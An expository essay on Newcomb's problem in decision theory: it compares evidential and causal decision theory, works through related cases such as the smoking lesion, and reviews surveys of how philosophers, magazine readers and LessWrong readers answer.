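# Newcomb's Problem: Why People Take One Box, and What Their Judgement Is Worth to Decision Theory

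## The problem and the two arguments

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record studied you and forecast your choice. If it expected you to take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it expected you to take both, it left the closed box empty. You know all this, but not what the predictor forecast.

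Many people feel drawn to take only the closed box, although nothing they do now can change what is in it. Others think it obvious that you should take the $1,000 as well. Each side can defend its answer with a general principle of rational choice. The two principles agree about almost every ordinary decision, which is why philosophers have cared so much about this imaginary one. It is also unclear whether the attraction of taking one box is a sign of what rationality requires or a by-product of something else, such as half-believing that taking one box will put the money in it.

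William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, stated the problem in 1960 but never published it. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), he discussed it at length with the philosopher Robert Nozick, the physicist Martin Kruskal and the writer Martin Gardner. Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Gardner brought it to a mass readership in July 1973 through his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. Readers sent more than 650 pages of letters. Nozick agreed to read them, and his response makes up most of a second column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

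In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, and the player had "enormous confidence" in the predictor but no exact figure for its accuracy. David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), make the smaller box transparent and set the accuracy at 90 per cent, as many other writers do.

### The case for two boxes

Write M for the large sum and K for the small one. With two possible acts and two possible predictions, there are four outcomes.

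| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 (M) | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 (M + K) | $1,000 (K) |

If the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, by $1,000 in each state, and this argument does not depend on how likely the million is to be there.

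Nozick sharpened the point by imagining that the closed box has a transparent far side and that someone has been looking through it for a week. That person already knows whether the million is there, and it is hard to see why their presence should alter what you ought to do. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a related argument, which also goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and has promised to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so you might as well follow it, and the same reasoning applies even if there is no such friend. In most decisions under uncertainty you have to guess which act is best in light of all the facts, but in this case you know that it is taking both boxes.

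Dominance reasoning can go wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chances of passing. Dominance is reliable only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box are *causally* independent of your choice, because it has no effect on them, but not *probabilistically* independent, because learning what you chose would change anyone's estimate of what is inside. Most of the dispute is about which kind of independence dominance requires.

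Some two-boxers do not rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle because of counterexamples. They argue for taking both boxes using a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

### The case for one box

The opposing argument starts from the predictor's record. The predictor has very probably foreseen your choice, so you will very probably get $1,000,000 if you take only the closed box and $1,000 if you take both. On this argument, you should take only the closed box.

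Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the general rule behind this argument: choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it. Its formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability you give to S on learning that you do A, and u(A, S) is how good the outcome of A is in that state. Let R be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and suppose that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Then

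V(one box) = R × M + (1 − R) × 0 = RM

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R)M + K

With R = 0.9, one-boxing comes to $900,000. Two-boxing comes to a tenth of a million plus the sure thousand, or $101,000.

The predictor need not be anywhere near that good. EDT favours one box whenever

RM > (1 − R)M + K

Taking (1 − R)M from both sides leaves (2R − 1)M > K, and so

R > (1 + K/M) / 2

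In the standard case, K/M is one thousandth and the threshold is 0.5005, a figure that many of Gardner's readers worked out. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If M is ten times K, it rises to 0.55. If the sums are equal, it reaches 1, and no predictor could be accurate enough.

A threshold so close to a coin toss can seem to count against EDT. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes a game show whose producers have used software to guess each contestant's choice from social media accounts, with 51 per cent accuracy. The sums are $1,000,000 and $10,000, so the threshold is 0.505, and EDT values one-boxing at $510,000 and two-boxing at $500,000. Gallow thinks it is easy to see that you should take both prizes. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. The statistician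 Radford Neal doubts this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), and says that many people would still take one. Both are guesses about behaviour, and the formula has no point between 0.5005 and 1 at which the character of the choice changes.

The exact cutoff depends on the assumption about money, and is different for someone who values the first thousand dollars far more than the last thousand of a million. The political scientist William Riker wrote to Gardner suggesting that one-boxers and two-boxers simply value money differently. Nozick replied that two people could make the same choices among ordinary gambles, which is how such valuations are measured, and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

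### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. One common formula for it is

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

where the states S now cover only matters that your act cannot influence. The one change from EDT is that P(S) has replaced P(S | A), so that what your act would reveal about those matters no longer counts in its favour or against it. Let p be your probability that the million is in the closed box. Then

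U(one box) = pM

U(both boxes) = p(M + K) + (1 − p)K = pM + K

Two-boxing is ahead by K, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor.

CDT grew out of attempts to deal with this problem. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability in the expected-utility formula with the probability of a conditional sentence, such as "if I were to take both boxes, the prediction would have been one box". Because the act does not affect the prediction, that sentence is as probable as the statement that the prediction was one box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis later wrote versions of CDT that don't use such conditionals. The versions can give different answers in special cases, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they all give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

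It may seem odd that CDT leaves p open when the predictor's accuracy is known. The reason is that p depends on how confident you are about your own choice. Gallow traces this dependence for the 51 per cent game show. With R = 0.9 and the standard sums, it looks like this:

| Your confidence that you will take one box | p | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
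| 50% | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

A follower of CDT compares the two figures within a row, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 in each. A follower of EDT compares figures from different rows: the $900,000 for one-boxing when you are sure to one-box, and the $101,000 for two-boxing when you are sure to two-box. So the two theories can share every probability in the table and still disagree about which comparison matters. (Functional decision theory, a later rival to both, also favours one box, on different grounds.)

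### What keeps the theories apart

Small changes to the story make the conflict disappear, so its conditions need stating with some care. Neal gives an unusually full list.

The predictor must fill the boxes before you deliberate, and you must then have ample time to think. Several of Gardner's correspondents said their choice would depend on this. If the predictor were still watching while they considered the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that it could see them do so. They were right to care about the timing, because your thinking then helps to cause the prediction, and a causal decision theorist also has reason to start leaning towards one box.

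The problem must also exclude backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Neal's predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. If your choice could fill the box in the past, one-boxing would *cause* you to receive a million, and CDT would endorse it.

The predictor has to be accurate for each choice separately. Suppose 99 per cent of players take both boxes and the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone. It is right 99 per cent of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore objected in 1975 that high overall accuracy does not settle the answer. To avoid this problem, Neal stipulates that the predictor succeeds at the same rate, R, among one-boxers and two-boxers.

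Finally, nothing you know may separate you from the other players. If B stands for everything you know, including your habits and your first inclination about the boxes, then

P(correct | one box, B) = P(correct | both boxes, B) = R

This is the condition a story most easily breaks without anyone noticing. Neal's example is a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle named Cassandra predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. Her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. The student takes both and wins only $1,000. Viger, Hefer and Viger favour one-boxing and mean her to look foolish, but Neal points out that she could work out that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, and that her closed box was therefore empty. For someone who knows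 that, choosing one box is no longer evidence of a million, so a follower of EDT would also take both.

Randomizing causes the same sort of trouble. Suppose half the players decide to take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of the chance device. It predicts "one" for the first group and "both" for the second, and is right 80 per cent of the time. But a player who has just settled on 0.8 can infer that the million is in the closed box. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the player to randomize. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated, though he adds that players in the standard problem seldom have a reason to randomize.

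The problem also assumes that you care only about the money and play only once. If you expected to play again, you would have a reputation to protect.

### News value and efficacy

EDT measures how glad you should be to learn that you had performed an act. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the theory, saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a piece of news, because in acting "you make the news". Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, calls what EDT measures the act's news value and contrasts it with efficacy value, the extent to which you expect the act to bring about good results. An act that indicates good things is *auspicious*, and one that produces them is *efficacious*. Auspicious acts are usually efficacious too, because acts mostly indicate good results by causing them. One-boxing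 is auspicious but not efficacious, because it would be excellent news about what is in the box but can't change what someone else put there yesterday.

Joyce opens his book by putting the reader in a case of this kind. He announces that a "patsy gene" makes its carriers both interested in decision theory and easy to swindle, and that research has shown that anyone who reads as far as page 3 has it. Reading on does no harm and is rather enjoyable. Should you turn the page? Stopping would be welcome evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't change whether you have it, and you would miss the rest of the book.

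Causal decision theorists accuse EDT of "managing the news", of recommending acts because they are evidence of good outcomes. Skyrms noticed a peculiar consequence of EDT. Suppose the predictor offers to tell you what is in the closed box before you choose. Once you knew, your choice would give you no further information about the contents, so you would take both boxes even if you followed EDT. But if you are going to take both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the closed box empty. Accepting the offer therefore has a news value of about $101,000, compared with $900,000 for refusing it and then taking only the closed box. A follower of EDT would pay a good deal to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on the decision.

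EDT has its own attractions. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, while CDT needs some account of causal influence, which philosophers have long found hard to define. EDT also preserves the intuition that a rational person never chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one, in Jeffrey's sense of desirability. Joyce, who favours CDT, conceded in his 1999 book that EDT had the better mathematical foundations, and he wrote the book largely to remedy this.

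### The smoking lesion

Causal decision theorists think their strongest evidence comes from cases with the same structure but no predictor. The best known is the smoking lesion. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a gene (in some tellings a lesion) tends to cause both. You would enjoy smoking a little and would very much like not to have cancer. Should you smoke?

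The hypothesis has a real history: in the 1950s tobacco companies promoted a common genetic cause as an explanation for the high cancer rates among smokers. They assumed that people who believed it would carry on smoking. Schwarz's chapter shows with a toy model that followers of EDT apparently would not. Let smoking without cancer be worth 1, neither smoking nor cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and cancer without smoking −10. Let the probability of cancer be 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you do not. Then

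V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT favours abstaining, yet you are better off by 1 if you smoke, whether or not you have the gene. The case has the form of Newcomb's problem, with the gene in place of the prediction and the pleasure of smoking in place of the $1,000.

Philosophers generally suppose that most people who consider this case side with CDT, including some who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Their evidence is mostly their own sense of what is obvious. In a blog post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz reports that some have found intuitions clearer in such medical cases than in Newcomb's problem, which is notoriously divisive. Nozick was more emphatic about an earlier example of his own, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two died young of an inherited disease, and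 the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that would be evidence that he does not carry the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and was sure that everyone would agree.

Defenders of EDT answer that the lesion case, described realistically, is not a counterexample. The gene presumably works by giving people a desire to smoke. If you feel that desire, you already have evidence that you have the gene, and smoking gives you no more. Given that desire, the probability of cancer is the same whether or not you smoke, so EDT lets you smoke. This is called the "tickle defence", after the noticeable urge it relies on. Gallow objects that people cannot always detect their own desires, and that even when they can, they may not know how those desires will affect their choice.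 He adds that someone who acts without reflection will have noticed no such urge, though we may still want to ask whether EDT counts the act as rational.

Gallow's objections show that the defence will not cover every case, but it still weakens the lesion example as a test of intuition. Newcomb's problem stipulates that your inclinations provide no evidence beyond what your choice provides. Someone picturing a smoker naturally pictures a craving, which does provide further evidence, and for that smoker EDT and CDT agree. So a reader who says "smoke" may not be siding with CDT against EDT.

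Nozick favoured two boxes himself but was wary of relying too heavily on such parallels. In Gardner's column, he warned that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who wants to apply the verdict about the gene to the boxes has to explain why the boxes seem less clear, and the explanation must not give a reason to choose differently. He applied the same standard to one-boxers who wrote in to say that the problem was no different from one in which you choose first, in the open, and the predictor fills the box afterwards.

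## What people say they would do

Nozick was sure that everyone would agree about the son who gives up scholarship for baseball, but he was less hopeful about the boxes. He wrote that what to do is perfectly clear to almost everyone, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what that is. Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, quotes this remark and also reports that Newcomb himself asked "why fight a God-like being?" and would have taken only the closed box.

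Nozick gave only his impression of how people choose, but others have since counted their answers. The usual summary of the results is that philosophers lean towards two boxes and most other people towards one. The earliest figures come from letters to Gardner. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran a small experiment in 1979. David Bourget and David Chalmers polled their fellow philosophers in 2009 and 2020, in the PhilPapers Surveys. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where decision theory is a favourite subject, included the problem in its 2012 survey of readers.

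In the table, the first three percentages in each row are shares of everyone who took part. The last column leaves out people who chose neither answer.

| Date | Who answered | What they were answering | One box | Both boxes | Neither | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 148 readers who wrote to Gardner | A magazine column containing both arguments | 60% | 25% | 15% | 71% |
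| 1979 | 19 participants in MacCrimmon and Larsson's study | A Newcomb choice, in an experiment | 89% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| 2009 | 931 philosophy faculty | "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" | 21% | 31% | 47% | 40% |
| 2009 | 217 philosophy undergraduates | The same question | 18% | 16% | 65% | 53% |
| 2012 | 1,183 LessWrong readers | A survey item headed "Newcomb's problem" | 61% | 7% | 32% | 90% |
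| 2020 | 1,785 philosophers | The same question as in 2009 | 19% | 23% | 58% | 44% |

### Gardner's readers and the first experiment

The count in Gardner's 1974 column covers the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine readers thought you should take only the closed box, and 37 thought you should take both. Of the other 22, five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction.

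*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a paper about experiments with the general public, gives a different count of the replies, with 483 out of 652 for one box. Neither number is in the 1974 column, where the nearest figure is the "more than 650 pages" of letters that Nozick read. The share for one box is similar on both counts, at 74 per cent in the paper and 71 per cent of the readers in the column who chose a side.

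Readers who gave the same answer often had different reasons for it. Many one-boxers took the dominance argument to be an attempt to outwit the predictor, and objected that the predictor would foresee this. Nozick replied that they had misunderstood the argument, since someone who accepts it expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov would have taken both "without hesitation". He expected to lose the million and thought the loss worth it as "a vote, however futile, for free will", not because of dominance. Other readers' choices depended on when the prediction was made. In the column, Nozick did not specify whether the predictor finishes before you start to think about the boxes, so these readers were answering two different problems.

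For these reasons the letters are poor evidence about which decision theory people follow. Asimov's vote was not based on CDT, and a reader who took one box because tricking the predictor seemed hopeless may never have considered whether dominance applies.

The letters are also a self-selected sample. The readership as a whole would have been evenly split if one-boxers were only 2.4 times as likely as two-boxers to write in (89 divided by 37). That isn't far-fetched, because many of the one-boxers had worked out the expected winnings and saw no problem, and people who find a well-known puzzle easy have a reason to write to the magazine that printed it. But two-boxers who found it easy had the same reason, so the true one-box majority could equally have been larger than the letters suggest.

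In the first controlled study, by MacCrimmon and Larsson, 17 of the 19 participants took one box. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of one-boxers would run from about 67 to 99 per cent. The sample size may not be the study's most serious weakness. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, it is unclear whether the participants understood that their choice had no effect on the prediction. Anyone who thought it did was responding to a different problem from Newcomb's.

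### What philosophers say

Bourget and Chalmers asked only "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", without describing the boxes, the sums or the predictor, so respondents had to know the problem already to understand the question. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official tables for 2020, 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with it, the most for any of the survey's 40 main questions. The figures that writers usually quote, 31 per cent for one box and 39 per cent for two, are shares of the remaining 1,071. Another 31 per cent of those gave some other reply, such as being undecided.

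Philosophers' answers barely changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. When responses are counted in the same way and at comparable departments, one-boxing went from 21.3 to 20.1 per cent and two-boxing from 31.4 to 31.2. Both camps appear to have grown in the headline percentages because the published 2009 total includes respondents who were unfamiliar with the problem, while the 2020 total leaves them out.

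Two-boxing is therefore the more popular answer among philosophers. It falls short of a majority even among those who know the problem, but most specialists in decision theory favour it. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post written soon after the 2012 survey, reports that of 31 such specialists in 2009, 19 favoured two boxes, eight favoured one, and four gave neither answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, also a LessWrong post, reports that of 48 specialists in 2020, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one.

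No other field comes close to that margin. At the departments comparable to those of 2009, these were the 2020 answers from some of the larger groups, again leaving out people who did not know the problem:

| Field | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
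| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |

Only two fields leaned towards one box: aesthetics, and Greek and Roman philosophy. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author is a convinced one-boxer, suggests that people in such fields may have absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy and so answer more as the public would. It also notes that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality do not fit this explanation, since they preferred two boxes by 54 per cent to 23. The guess also rests on very few responses. Of the 14 aestheticians, four chose one box and three chose two. Of the 17 specialists in ancient philosophy, seven chose one box and five chose two.

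Undergraduates were more inclined than faculty to take one box, as expected. In 2009, 40 undergraduates favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while faculty preferred two boxes by 292 to 198. Studying philosophy may turn people into two-boxers, but nobody followed the same students through their careers, so the difference could also arise because people who favour two boxes are more likely to stay in philosophy. Decision theorists, for example, liked decision theory enough to specialize in it, perhaps because they already found its standard arguments convincing. The comparison also rests on only 75 undergraduates, because more than half of those surveyed said that they did not know the problem well enough to answer.

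Religious belief is also weakly correlated with the answer. In the 2009 data, most theists with an opinion were one-boxers, while atheists tended to be two-boxers. The correlation was 0.125 across the 655 people who answered both questions. That is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation in answers, so it is little help in guessing how a particular believer will choose. In 2020 the 15 philosophers of religion preferred two boxes by six to five, although most people in that field are theists.

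### Experts who disagree

The LessWrong figures count against the idea that people come to accept two-boxing once they understand the arguments. The forum's readers had thought about the problem a good deal, and they preferred one box by 726 to 78. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that most of those asked were at least 99 per cent confident in their answer. So one group that knows the arguments favours one box by about nine to one, while another favours two boxes by more than three to one.

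Social influence could account for much of this. Nearly all the forum's posts about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or taken it for granted, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's most influential writer, had defended it forcefully. The post's author, also a one-boxer, suspected that some readers would have moved towards two-boxing if academic decision theorists had been there to argue for it. The same suspicion applies to academic decision theorists, who learn the subject from teachers and textbooks that mostly favour CDT.

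There is still a reason to give the specialists' answers more weight than letters from a magazine's readers. Specialists know that the prediction is already made, that the choice has no effect on it, and that nobody should expect to fool the predictor, so they are answering Newcomb's problem rather than an easier puzzle like it. That makes their answers better evidence of what people think about the real problem, though not necessarily correct. LessWrong's regulars mostly understood the conditions too, and they favoured one box.

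### Do most people take one box?

In most polls outside academic philosophy, more people have chosen one box than two. But the largest polls have been the closest to an even split, which suggests that some of the lopsided results reflect who happened to answer. None of the polls in the table used a random sample of the public.

Most of the respondents also already knew the arguments for each choice. Gardner's readers had both in front of them, and the philosophers and LessWrong readers who chose a side had usually met both before. Their answers partly reflect which argument persuaded them rather than their first reaction to the problem. That reaction may well differ from their considered judgement, and someone who thinks about the problem for long enough can become unable to tell the two apart.

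No real money was at stake either. Asimov gave up only an imaginary million for the sake of free will, and he might have reconsidered in front of a real box. The questions also don't clearly separate what you *would* do from what you *should* do. Gardner's tally is of what readers believed one should take. Someone who thinks two-boxing is rational but expects to lose their nerve and take one box could truthfully give either answer, depending on how they understood the question.

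Doubts about the predictor can inflate the number of two-boxers. Seventeen of the 148 letter-writers rejected the set-up outright. Some argued on physical grounds, for instance that the predictor would have to collect information faster than light to know every signal that would reach your eyes. Others thought that predictable decisions could not be free, and that the problem therefore both requires and rules out a real choice. A reader who took both boxes because they thought the predictor was no better than a coin toss, without saying so, would be counted among the 37 two-boxers, although EDT also recommends taking both boxes at that level of accuracy. The mistaken belief that your choice affects the money adds one-boxers, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

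The second of these could be large enough to reverse the majority. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that most participants took one box in its first study, but most took two in a second study that did more to rule out backward causation. If changing the description can reverse the majority, "most people one-box" is at best true of the problem as people tend to hear it, and may be false of the problem Nozick posed.

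The weaker claim that some people take one box while understanding the problem is much better supported. Even among the decision theorists surveyed in 2020, the group least inclined to take one box, about 22 per cent of those who chose a side chose one box. These one-boxers knew the dominance argument as well as anyone, and few of them can have thought that their choice would affect what was in the box.

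## The argument from average winnings

One-boxers who understand the problem can usually explain their choice. They say that players who take only the closed box mostly go home with a million dollars, while players who take both mostly go home with a thousand. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, writes in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) that this is probably the most popular argument for one-boxing. Someone can give this argument while accepting every condition of the problem, including that the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

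### Two tables for one problem

The argument's apparent strength depends partly on how you lay out the possibilities. The usual table of outcomes has a column for each prediction. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright add a second table with the same acts and sums, but with one column for when the predictor is right and one for when the predictor is wrong.

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
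|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 (M) | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 (K) | $1,001,000 (M + K) |

Now neither choice dominates. One-boxing does far better in the left column and two-boxing far better in the right. If the predictor is right nine times out of ten, the left column looks like the one that matters, and the choice seems to be between a million and a thousand, as Lawrence Davis put it in 1977. Two-boxing still guarantees an extra $1,000, but you have to compare cells diagonally to see it. If the million is in the box, you get $1,000,000 by one-boxing (top left) or $1,001,000 by two-boxing (bottom right). If it isn't, you get $0 by one-boxing (top right) or $1,000 by two-boxing (bottom left).

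The columns of the usual table are causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice, while the reverse is true of Schmidtz and Wright's second table. Given Neal's condition of equal accuracy, your choice is no evidence about which column of the second table you are in. But it helps to determine the column, because if the prediction was "one box", taking both boxes makes the predictor wrong.

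The right/wrong table would suit a different game, in which you choose first and whoever fills the box then learns your choice over a telephone line that garbles one message in ten. Your choice would influence what goes into the box but not whether the line garbles the message, so you should clearly take one box. Reasoning from dominance there would repeat the mistake of the student who doesn't study.

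Schmidtz and Wright's rule is to look for columns that your choice doesn't causally affect, take the dominant act if there is one, and otherwise calculate with conditional probabilities. For Newcomb's problem as Nozick stated it, this means using the usual table and taking both boxes. A follower of EDT can reject the rule, but has no need for the right/wrong table, because EDT's formula gives the same results with either table. So the right/wrong table can make one-boxing more attractive without adding any reason for it.

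Other ways of telling the story make taking both boxes more appealing. Schmidtz and Wright imagine you walking out of the door with the closed box under your arm when someone runs up waving a thousand-dollar bill. They think there would be no controversy about taking it. In Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, an "evil genius" gives you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep. You must then decide whether to pay her £1,000. If she predicted years ago that you would pay, the cheque is for £1,000,000, and otherwise it is for £1,000. Keeping your money corresponds to two-boxing, and it leaves you £1,000 better off whatever the cheque is for. Paying her feels like throwing money away, while leaving a box on a table may not. Since the structure is the same, anyone whose answer changes with the telling is responding to something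 other than the structure.

### From winnings to rationality

The argument takes its name from a taunt. As Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers liked to ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Huw Price spelled the argument out in 2012, in steps that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives roughly as follows:

1. On average, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem win more than people who take both.
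2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT, which recommends two-boxing, recommends what foreseeably does worse.
5. So it is rational to take one box, and CDT is wrong.

The first step follows from the description of the problem, so it needs no experiment. With R = 0.9, one-boxers again average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A two-boxer might get lucky and win $1,001,000, but as Gallow explains in *Riches and Rationality*, over enough rounds people's average winnings are almost certain to be close to those figures.

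The dispute is about the fifth step. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells points out that this step can't simply rest on the principle that a rational choice is one with the highest expected return. EDT's formula calculates this same "expected return", so the principle is just EDT, which causal decision theorists already reject. Wells thinks the argument is better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. This version doesn't assume EDT, but it fails if something else explains the difference in wealth better.

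### What the two-boxers had in front of them

Causal decision theorists have another explanation, which Gibbard and Harper gave in 1978 and Lewis and Joyce later endorsed. The predictor rewards a disposition that it finds in people before they choose, so the riches, as Lewis put it, "were reserved for the irrational". Someone with a full box chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and someone with an empty box chooses between nothing and $1,000. One-boxers usually face the first choice and two-boxers the second. Two-boxers end up with less because they had worse options, even though they took the better of the two.

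Wells supports this explanation with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes and sums are the same, but yesterday a reliable observer looked at you and put the million in the closed box if you seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is far richer because of good opportunities, despite making the bad decision to leave $1,000 behind every month. Green could not have done any better. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, it rewards people for a neural property just as the observer rewards them for blue eyes.

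Bluecomb shows that people who choose worse can end up richer. It is less clear whether Newcomb's one-boxers chose worse. In Bluecomb you know the colour of your own eyes, so taking one box tells you nothing new about the money, and EDT recommends taking both, as Wells notes. In Newcomb's problem you don't know what the scan found, and your choice is strong evidence about it, so EDT recommends taking one.

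*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues against the complaint that the game rewards irrationality. Someone could design a game to reward a bad rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will decide, not to how you decide it, so two-boxers can't complain that it has penalized their way of reasoning. This is a fair answer to the complaint about irrationality, but it doesn't answer the point about opportunities, because a two-boxer with an empty box had no way to get a million, whatever the predictor was responding to.

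Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone. He considered a predictor who leaves the million only for people about to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard, which would put one-boxers in the two-boxers' position. No such game is possible, because if taking one box were the irrational choice, it would be excellent evidence of a million, and EDT would recommend it. The same reasoning applies to taking both boxes. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could make rational people foreseeably poor, and Lewis regretfully called the result a "standoff".

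### What counts as an opportunity

Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must be between people with equal opportunities, but disagrees with causal decision theorists about which people have them. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the essay collection, quotes Ahmed's two definitions of an opportunity. You have a *C-opportunity* to get a prize if you get it because of what you do, or would have had a real chance of getting it if you had acted differently. You have an *E-opportunity* to get a prize if your confidence that you will get it depends on what you currently intend to do.

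Someone with a full box and someone with an empty one have different C-opportunities. They have the same E-opportunities, because neither knows what is in the box and each becomes more confident that it holds $1 million as they lean towards taking only that box. Two-boxers are always $1,000 richer than one-boxers with the same C-opportunities, but one-boxers are richer on average when players are compared by E-opportunities instead.

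Spencer doubts that equal E-opportunities are enough for a fair comparison, because you can improve someone's E-opportunities just by deluding them. If poor people could not become rich, you could still give them the E-opportunity to do so by convincing them that hard work would make them rich.

In the 2019 paper, Ahmed argues that a two-boxer can miss a chance of the million in a more familiar sense of "chance". Ahmed borrows a kind of story that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern which always appears just before a decision to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. But Jones votes for Obama unprompted, so Black does nothing. Philosophers who use such stories typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

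Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. One button pays $1,000 and the other pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that always comes before pressing the second button, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the $1,000 button corresponds to two-boxing. Jones presses it and gets only $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed the other button, and that Black had made sure there was no opportunity to press it without getting the million. He concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

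Ahmed claims only that this follows if the usual verdict about the vote is correct, and a causal decision theorist can reject that verdict. The chip never detected the pattern, and if Jones had chosen differently while those earlier facts stayed the same, Black would not have stepped in. In this sense, Jones could have voted for McCain but could not have had the million.

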